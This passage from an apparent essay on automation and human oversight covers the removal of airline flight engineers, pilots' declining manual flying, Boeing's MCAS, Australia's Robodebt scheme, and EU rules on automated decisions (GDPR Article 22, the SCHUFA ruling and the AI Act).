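Telephone operators are a poor guide to what happens when people lose the power to make decisions, because operators had very little authority. The caller had already chosen whom to call, and the operator carried out the request. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish between how many other tasks depend on a task and how much authority goes with it. Call switching was central to AT&T's business, but it didn't put the women who did it in charge of the company.

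The discretion operators had went mostly to other people. If the story about Strowger is true, an operator could influence which undertaker got a customer. Dial telephones gave callers more control by letting them make that choice themselves. The newspapers and the Women's Bureau were responding to lost jobs, but those jobs had involved few decisions. Flight engineers, whom airlines later removed from the cockpit, had more responsibility than operators.

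## Airline cockpits, flight engineers and manual flying

Large airliners of the 1960s usually carried a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who sat at a side panel and watched the engines, fuel and other systems. Today's airliners fly with two pilots. Eliminating the engineer's whole role led to strikes, arbitration and a presidential inquiry. Over the same decades, pilots handed most of the flying to automation one task at a time, and in 2016 the US regulator still couldn't say how often they flew by hand.

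### Fifty years of argument over one seat

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the dispute over crew size to the 1930s, when Pan American began carrying mechanics to make repairs at remote airfields. In 1948, after several accidents involving four-engine aircraft, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

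The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule in 1965, so the law no longer required a particular crew role. Manufacturers instead had to show that the crew they proposed could handle the workload, which the FAA divided into functions such as navigation, avoiding collisions and controlling the flight path.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, wanted three people in the cockpit. The FAA had certified Boeing's 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but United Airlines flew it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Pilots at Wien, a small airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the 737's crew to two. An emergency board appointed by President Carter ended the dispute in 1979.

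In August 1980 the FAA certified another jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for two pilots. ALPA objected, and its members prepared to walk out. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reports that an agreement with the union averted the walkout on March 2, 1981, and that the government then named a task force. President Reagan gave the task force 120 days. Its three members were McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Drinkwater, the head of aircraft operations at a NASA research center; and Leaf, an Air Force general. They held ten days of public hearings and observed dozens of flights from the cockpit.

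### What the task force counted

ALPA argued that a third person could relieve overloaded pilots, look out for other aircraft and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored crew member distracts the others. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

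The task force compiled a list of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had listed crew error as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
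| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the three-person Boeing 747, whose accidents were largely turbulence injuries. The bottom row favors three-person crews, but the rates imply that their flights averaged about 1.8 hours, against 0.9 for two-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so counting by the hour makes aircraft on long flights look safer.

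Other evidence partly supported the union. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions where a three-person crew noticed the other aircraft in time to act, the third person saw it first 37 percent of the time. That was slightly more than a third, even though the third person's seat had the worst view. McLucas and colleagues gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and often didn't state the crew size. They also noted that three-person crews had more near-collisions per departure.

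The task force concluded that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that a third couldn't be justified on safety grounds. It expected the same of the planned Boeing 757 and 767, if they were certified. The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. The task force had found no reliable difference between two- and three-person crews, which doesn't show that two are as safe as three, especially with only 74 crew-related accidents to compare. But ALPA had the harder case to make, because aircraft with two pilots already made 42 percent of US airline passenger departures in 1980, and none of those flights had a fatal accident that year.

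The inquiry into the flight engineer's role had to examine tasks in detail. ALPA counted the duties in operating manuals and checklists and found a higher workload in two-person cockpits. McLucas and colleagues objected that many of these duties came before takeoff or after landing, when there was time to do them, and that a count ignores how fast events arrive and how hard each task is. The manufacturer had measured how long visible tasks took, but this left out mental work such as monitoring, so the manufacturer also had FAA and company pilots fly airline-style schedules for three days in a row, with simulated equipment failures and illness. ALPA pointed out that the pilots made numerous errors on these flights even though the workload was low.

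The flight engineer's role disappeared from new US airliners after the ruling. Automatic systems and the two pilots took over its duties, while the captain kept final authority over the flight. A count of crew members shows the change immediately, and everyone affected knew about it years in advance.

Some critics had asked the FAA to recertify crew sizes periodically as flying conditions changed, but the task force considered ordinary inspections sufficient. It expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the next 20 years, and it recommended more research on how automation was affecting crews.

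### Who flies the aircraft

The autopilot can now control an airliner from just after takeoff until landing. It holds the altitude and follows the route, while a separate system adjusts the thrust. Pilots program the flight, watch the instruments and update the settings when conditions change.

New air traffic rules have also encouraged automation. Airlines must use the autopilot where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, as they do at most cruising altitudes above 29,000 feet. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, counted more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automated navigation. These changes could save fuel or fit more aircraft into the sky, but together they left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

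In 1996, the FAA reported on problems between flight crews and automation. To update that work, a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, researchers and pilots reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary incident reports and observations from 9,155 ordinary flights for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Manual handling errors played a part in over 60 percent of the accidents. In more than half, investigators had described the pilots as out of the control loop, meaning they weren't following the flight closely enough to take over when necessary.

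The group selected these accidents because they involved flight-path systems, so the percentages don't apply to accidents in general. "Manual handling" was also a broad category that included missing a taxiway or setting the flaps wrongly. The figures show that manual errors matter in this kind of accident, but not that pilots' skills have declined.

Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines usually don't collect data on it. Pilots also still do a lot on ordinary flights. Only about one in ten of the flights observed went exactly as the crew had originally programmed it, and equipment malfunctioned on about one in five. A tally of autopilot hours would leave out most of the pilots' interventions.

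In a January 2013 alert, the FAA warned airlines that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It cited a recent analysis that had found an increase in manual handling errors. NBAA (2013), a business aviation association, reported that the FAA wanted crews to fly by hand when their workload was low. Airlines did not have to follow this recommendation.

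### What the FAA could not count

The 2016 audit began after members of Congress asked whether the FAA was overseeing pilots' training for automated cockpits. The auditors mention the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013, in which the crew misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft fly too slowly.

Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but nobody had checked the figure across the industry. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and none specified how much time new pilots should spend flying by hand in the simulator. Of 19 simulator training plans, five specifically mentioned monitoring, which by then was most of a pilot's work in the air.

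Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's advice, but its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, also found that airlines differed widely. Some required full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever they could at lower altitudes.

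Asking the pilots wouldn't have settled the question, because a 2010 study cited by the auditors suggests that pilots can overestimate their own skill. The study tested 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they had to fly on basic instruments alone, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. The sample was small, and the pilots were tested only once, so the study doesn't show how much skill they had lost. Formal checks may also miss weak manual flying. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during a graded flight.

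The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of good monitoring and set standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA agreed to publish guidance on monitoring but rejected metrics as a basis for training. On manual practice, it pointed to a 2013 rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add more hand flying in simulators, including recovery from stalls. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the extra training would be enough, and they left both recommendations open.

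### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly using examples from industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't practice. Operators who started out controlling the process by hand can rely on that experience for a while, but their successors never get it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, where operators rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

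Research on pilots supports the argument but suggests that cognitive skills deteriorate more than handling skills. A 2014 NASA study found that pilots sometimes struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and to recognize failed instruments. The FAA's later guidance on manual flying cites the study as evidence that such cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. Simulator sessions devoted to steering would therefore address only part of the problem, because pilots also need practice at working out what is happening without help from the automation.

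The obvious reply to Bainbridge is that flying has become far safer. The 2013 working group credited automation with a significant part of that improvement, and reported that the fatality rate of US commercial air travel fell by 83 percent in the decade or so to 2007. Scovel (2017), then the Transportation Department's inspector general, told Congress that US airlines had gone more than seven years without a fatal passenger accident at home. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but air travel is still very safe by the standards of the 1970s.

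Automation is one reason accidents have fallen, along with more reliable engines, ground-proximity warnings and better training. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. Suppose automation prevents 90 percent of the situations in which a pilot has to rescue the aircraft, but lack of practice makes pilots twice as likely to fail in the rest. Accidents of this kind would still fall by 80 percent. Airlines would be right to automate, even though pilots would be less able to take over. A falling accident rate is therefore weak evidence of whether people could still do the work themselves.

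### MCAS

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software gained power over the aircraft while the number of pilots stayed the same. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017 by amending an older 737's certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) counts it as the 12th model derived from the original 737. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

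In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers. It needed two signals, a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and an unusually high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has to move further at low speeds to have the same effect. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

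Boeing had told the FAA about the earlier, weaker version. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers said they did not, and neither did the officials who decide how much training pilots need. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, but a jury later acquitted him.

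The larger role for MCAS therefore didn't prompt a new decision about training. Pilots who already flew the 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator time. Boeing's safety assessment didn't stop the change either. The company rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. With that rating, Boeing didn't have to do the detailed failure analysis required for more serious ratings. Yet congressional investigators found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

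A faulty sensor signal triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020), and regulators grounded the aircraft. The House committee's Democratic majority blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA."

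On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot, who was off duty, was riding in the cockpit. The crew switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely. The flight supports ALPA's case for an extra crew member, although a single flight can't outweigh the accident statistics from 1981.

A count of pilots would have shown no change while Boeing developed MCAS, and a list of their tasks would have shown almost none. The FAA needed a record of how far the software could move the tail without a pilot's agreement, how often, and based on how many sensors. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always counteract it. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

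### Does removing a role attract more scrutiny?

Aviation supports a limited version of the claim that people scrutinize changes to roles and overlook changes to tasks. A public hearing examined the removal of the flight engineer before the new generation of jets entered service. Regulators also studied the shift of flying tasks to automation from at least 1996, but they lacked basic figures, mostly gave advice, and drew much of their evidence from accidents that had already happened.

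The difference probably comes more from the law and the union than from roles as such. A manufacturer had to state the minimum crew and show that it was sufficient, and ALPA could threaten to stop the airlines from flying. Telephone operators also lost a whole role, but no rule set how many of them an exchange needed, and public attention didn't save their jobs. MCAS also supports this explanation. The law provided for a review of functions like it, but the review depended on Boeing telling the right people at the FAA what had changed. More scrutiny doesn't necessarily change the outcome either, since the flight engineers lost their seat despite a presidential inquiry.

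Proposals to remove another pilot are now attracting similar attention. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, which argues against any reduction, notes that US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner's flight deck. *Single-pilot airline operations* describes similar requirements in Europe and Britain but suggests they may change. One proposal would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, which could let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights.

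EASA studied that idea and reported in 2025 that nobody could show, with current cockpits, that it was as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included a pilot falling ill or asleep alone, a resting pilot waking up too groggy to help, and the loss of one pilot checking the other's work. ALPA had raised the first and last of these in 1981, about removing the flight engineer. To address these concerns, a regulator has to find out how often one pilot catches the other's mistakes, which airlines have little reason to measure while two pilots are at the controls.

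## Robodebt and the removal of one checking step

In July 2015, Australia's welfare agency stopped asking employers what people had earned before billing them for overpaid benefits. If a recipient didn't supply the figures, the agency used an average calculated from annual tax records. Over the next four years it billed hundreds of thousands of people this way, including some who owed nothing, under a scheme Australians call Robodebt. The agency didn't have to convince a regulator before dropping the check, as an airline does if it wants fewer pilots in the cockpit.

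The agency was the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through a program called Centrelink. A separate Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments.

### How the agency raised a debt

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the old and new procedures step by step. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about the federal government. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their pay to Centrelink. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared these reports with the pay employers had reported to the tax office, and found about 300,000 mismatches a year. Under the old procedure, it investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, because each one took up an officer's time.

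The officer asked the recipient for payslips. If the payslips didn't arrive or didn't settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the pay for each fortnight into a calculator. DHS guidelines allowed officers to average someone's annual pay only after they had tried every way to find the actual figures. The guidelines warned that averaging could give the wrong result if a person had worked for part of the year or had irregular earnings.

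| Step | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | Online system, from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match tax and benefit records | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Ask the recipient | Officer, with a legal notice | Letter asking the recipient to phone | Automatic letter sending the recipient online |
| Ask the employer | Officer, with legal powers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Calculate the debt | Officer, from fortnightly pay | Officer, using an average to fill any gaps | Software, using an average to fill any gaps |
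| Send the bill | After the officer's decision | After the officer's decision | Automatic |
| Review the debt | On request | On request | On request |

DHS stopped making inquiries to employers a year before it launched the online system. During that year officers applied the new rule by hand to about 100,000 cases, and the software then let DHS apply it to the rest. Officers still looked at some online cases, such as those where a recipient's figures seemed implausible. But if a recipient never replied, the software could average the pay, calculate a debt and send the bill without anyone at DHS looking at the case.

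### Thirteen fortnights without pay

An invented example shows how an honest person could end up with a debt. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and every dollar after that reduces it by 50 cents. A warehouse worker earns $1,800 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims the benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. The employer tells the tax office that it paid the worker $23,400 and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment.

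| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,800 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings ($23,400 ÷ 26) | $900 | $900 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $100 |

The average makes it look as if DHS overpaid the worker by $400 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total of $5,200. A 10 percent penalty brings the bill to $5,720. Under the old procedure, the employer's payroll records would have shown that the worker earned nothing after December, and DHS would have closed the case.

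Averaging can also make a debt too small. Under the same rules, someone who earned $800 every other fortnight and declared none of it would owe $350 for every four weeks, but averaging would put the debt at $300. DHS told Glenn that it had never modeled how often averaging produced debts that were too high or too low. Averaging is sure to be right only when earnings are completely stable. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of DSS data by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable ones.

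### Who had to prove it

DHS previously had to find evidence of a debt, but the new procedure required recipients to find evidence against it, without the legal power to demand an employer's records. Glenn describes Ms H, who stopped working for a business in November 2010 and claimed a benefit after moving away. Tax records showed her working there all year, so DHS billed her $5,874.53. The business had changed hands several times and she couldn't get payslips. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. DHS eventually reduced the debt to zero.

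Some people got debts because they answered DHS's letter truthfully. The letter asked them to "confirm" their income, and one security guard did so because the annual total was right. He didn't know that DHS would spread that total evenly over his period of employment, and DHS billed him $3,777.43. That debt also fell to zero after he supplied more detail.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The Commission found that DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so people would respond online. DHS's website advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Many former recipients had moved and never got the letters. In DHS's 2015 pilot, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so DHS could have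 expected averaging to become the normal method.

### Twenty thousand a week

From September 2016, DHS sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By January 27, 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system, according to DHS figures that the Commission cites.

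The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

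### Warnings inside and outside the government

In late 2014, before the scheme began, DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A briefing to two ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and falsely said that DHS would assess income as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a DHS manager intentionally misled DSS officers while that proposal was being prepared. The lawyers could only advise, and Cabinet approved the scheme without seeing their objection.

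By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the national welfare council had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. In a report that April, Glenn accurately described how this happened, criticized the burden on recipients, and suggested that DHS test a large sample of debts. But Glenn also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", and that the software's rules reflected the law.

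Part of the reason was deception. DSS had obtained a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no law or court case. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the plan to address the lawyers' concern. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

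A misleading statistic also reassured Glenn. About 20 percent of the people DHS contacted turned out to have no debt, about the same as under the old procedure. But an officer had normally checked the earnings in the old cases, while the online system recorded debts for people who hadn't replied. DHS had also moved on from the riskiest cases to less risky ones, so a sound procedure should probably have cleared a larger share of people than before. Ministers later cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, so the investigation may have prolonged the scheme.

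In a number of cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, correctly set debts aside because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. DHS obtained other evidence for those people but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings. Recipients also had to realize something was wrong before they could seek a ruling, and DHS's notices didn't explain how it had calculated the debt.

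In August 2018 a law firm gave DSS draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had the draft finalized. In March 2019 government lawyers told DHS that averaging couldn't establish the debt at issue in a Federal Court case. The following month the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying out the 2017 recommendations. DHS had persuaded the Ombudsman's office to leave legality out of that report.

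### The court case that ended averaging

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to change course. In the first, brought by a woman named Masterton, DHS recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The second applicant, Deanna Amato, learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87, according to Pro Bono Australia. Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address.

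The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without further evidence. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later, with both sides' agreement, the court issued orders in Amato's case. The government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*.

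The court succeeded because it could rule on the method, and the government expected to lose. The Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and DHS had treated each tribunal ruling as applying to only one person. But the case came more than four years after DHS stopped asking employers, and Amato had a public legal aid office to bring it for her.

The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a change of government and almost three years after averaging had ended, so it was too late to stop the scheme. But it obtained more than 958,000 documents and used them to establish how earlier investigations had failed.

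### From caseworkers to system designers

Long before Robodebt, Bovens and Zouridis described in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) how computers move discretion, the freedom to choose how a rule applies, from caseworkers to software designers. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly, with a lot of discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through a computer that limits what they can decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the staff mainly build the system, run it, or answer questions and complaints.

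Their main example is the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once judged each student personally, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The office brought in computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After 1986 the staff mostly typed in forms and the computer decided. By the late 1990s students were entering their own data.

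Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, since software doesn't take into account whether someone arrived by car. But someone has to turn the law into computer rules and decide what its vague terms mean. In their example, a court rejected the interpretation of travel expenses that designers had built into the student grants system. They asked who checks such choices and who holds the designers accountable.

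Robodebt fits this account well. A DHS officer used to decide, case by case, whether the evidence was good enough and whether averaging was a fair last resort. The scheme's designers made that choice once, for everyone. The most important designers were officials looking for budget savings, not programmers. They chose to rely on averages, and ministers approved the plan. Bovens and Zouridis do include legal and policy staff among the designers, but an audit of only the software would have started too late, because officers were already applying the rule by hand in 2015.

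The case fits less well with their view that computers had almost perfected the way agencies carry out the law. They expected the change to be easiest where the law consists of if-then rules, and the fortnightly income test is such a rule. But DHS lacked the fortnightly figures and used an annual one instead. The software repeated this mistake in every case with the same gap in the evidence, whereas a careless officer might have made it in a few.

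### What each count would have shown

Robodebt required no jump in capability. The software divided a person's total income by a number of fortnights, and DHS told Glenn that it had been averaging income since the early 1980s. The reorganization jump happened because DHS changed what it accepted as evidence. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a firm drops human checks when AI becomes reliable enough, because the firm must redo the work that AI gets wrong. DHS could drop its check without any gain in reliability because recipients bore much of the burden of its mistakes.

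A count of roles would have been misleading. DHS kept its compliance officers and brought in many temporary staff to handle inquiries when the online system worked badly. Someone tracking employment could have concluded that automation was creating work at the agency.

A count of automated tasks would have included the letters and the calculation but missed the most important change. DHS stopped making inquiries to employers without automating them, and recipients had to do the work instead. A monitor would have needed a list of the checks DHS made before each debt to notice this, much as the number of readings per scan revealed the change in Swedish breast screening. Even a count of debts would have understated the problem, because the online system produced only about 8 percent of the debt notices that DHS sent in 2016.

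The most useful figure would have been the share of debts calculated from averaged income, without confirmed fortnightly earnings. DHS could have collected it from July 2015, when officers still made the calculations. By January 2017 it had a figure of this kind, the 76 percent, but it kept averaging income for almost three more years.

### Did officials already know?

A fair objection is that Robodebt happened more because the departments were unwilling to act than because they lacked measurements. DSS had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, DHS knew how often it used averages, and tribunal members told DHS that the method didn't work. The departments would have learned little from another statistic.

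It is less clear how much individual officials knew. When the Federal Court approved a $112 million settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy, according to SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious' with the government's response*. The Royal Commission's evidence then reopened the question. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes a further payment of $548.5 million. The claims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) concerned whether ministers and officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found two of the six people it investigated corrupt and cleared the other four, though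 corruption is a narrower question than whether they should have acted.

The objection applies most strongly to the people running the scheme and less to those who were supposed to oversee them. Cabinet and the Ombudsman relied on what the departments told them, and tribunal members saw one case at a time. If DHS had been required to publish how many debts were based on averages, it would have been harder to claim that nothing had changed. But publicity alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because newspapers had explained the problem by January 2017 and ministers responded by attacking the critics.

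The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on benefits. It also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could have found the averaging without relying on DHS's account, but the recommendation doesn't mention a power to stop a scheme.

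## European law on which automated steps need oversight

Two European Union laws specify which kinds of automation need safeguards, but they apply to different units. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their purpose, and exempts some that only do a narrow task.

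### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's introduction gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organization can still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

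Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software refuses a loan and an officer signs the refusal without opening the file, the bank can argue that Article 22 no longer applies because a person took part. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines in 2018. Under these, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. But people outside the bank can't easily tell whether the officer reviewed the case carefully.

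### The SCHUFA score

A German case showed another way to deal with human approval that is only a formality. SCHUFA is a private company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan by assuming they will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders, who were its customers, made the actual decisions.

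The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court of Justice read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. Its effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

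The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, because the company had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain the score but generally wouldn't know how it worked. Treating the score as mere preparation would make it easy to get around Article 22.

Under the ruling, whether the score counts as an automated decision depends on how far it settles the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. Counting the bank's loan officers, or their tasks, wouldn't help apply this test. The bank's records of how often officers depart from the score would help, although officers who check every file may also agree with it nearly every time. The CJEU didn't have to work out whether officers were checking because it relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do, as Verfassungsblog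 (2023) pointed out. It also didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing on it "strongly".

The argument about a gap in protection also depends on there being three parties: an applicant, a scoring company and a lender. It is weaker when a bank runs its own scoring software, because the bank can explain the score itself. A court might then have to ask again whether the officer's review was real.

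OQ noticed this herself, and the ruling came more than five years after her first complaint in October 2018. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review. In February 2025 the CJEU built on the ruling in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract. The CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrets has to show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

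### Four ways off the high-risk list

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. Companies may sell systems for these uses, but they have to manage the risks, test the systems and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that only the intended purpose puts a system on the list. The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name can't take it off the list just by adding a human reviewer, so the Act avoids the problem with "solely".

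Under Article 6(3), however, a provider can exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school could use such a system to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
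- It performs a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting which applicants will do a job well is profiling, but grouping them by age may not be.

In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly, because they are meant to exempt systems that don't materially influence the outcome. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task, even though it only sorts them. Software that shows an official the relevant law may count as preparatory, but not if it also recommends what to do in the case. These readings could change, because the guidelines are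 not binding and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers assess whether their own systems are exempt. Before selling or using an exempt system, they must write down which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone, and register it in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

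The database could become Europe's closest equivalent to a record of task erosion in sensitive fields. But it will count products, so a document sorter used by 5,000 offices will have a single entry, which won't show whether anyone in those offices has stopped reading the documents.

### The rules in late 2026

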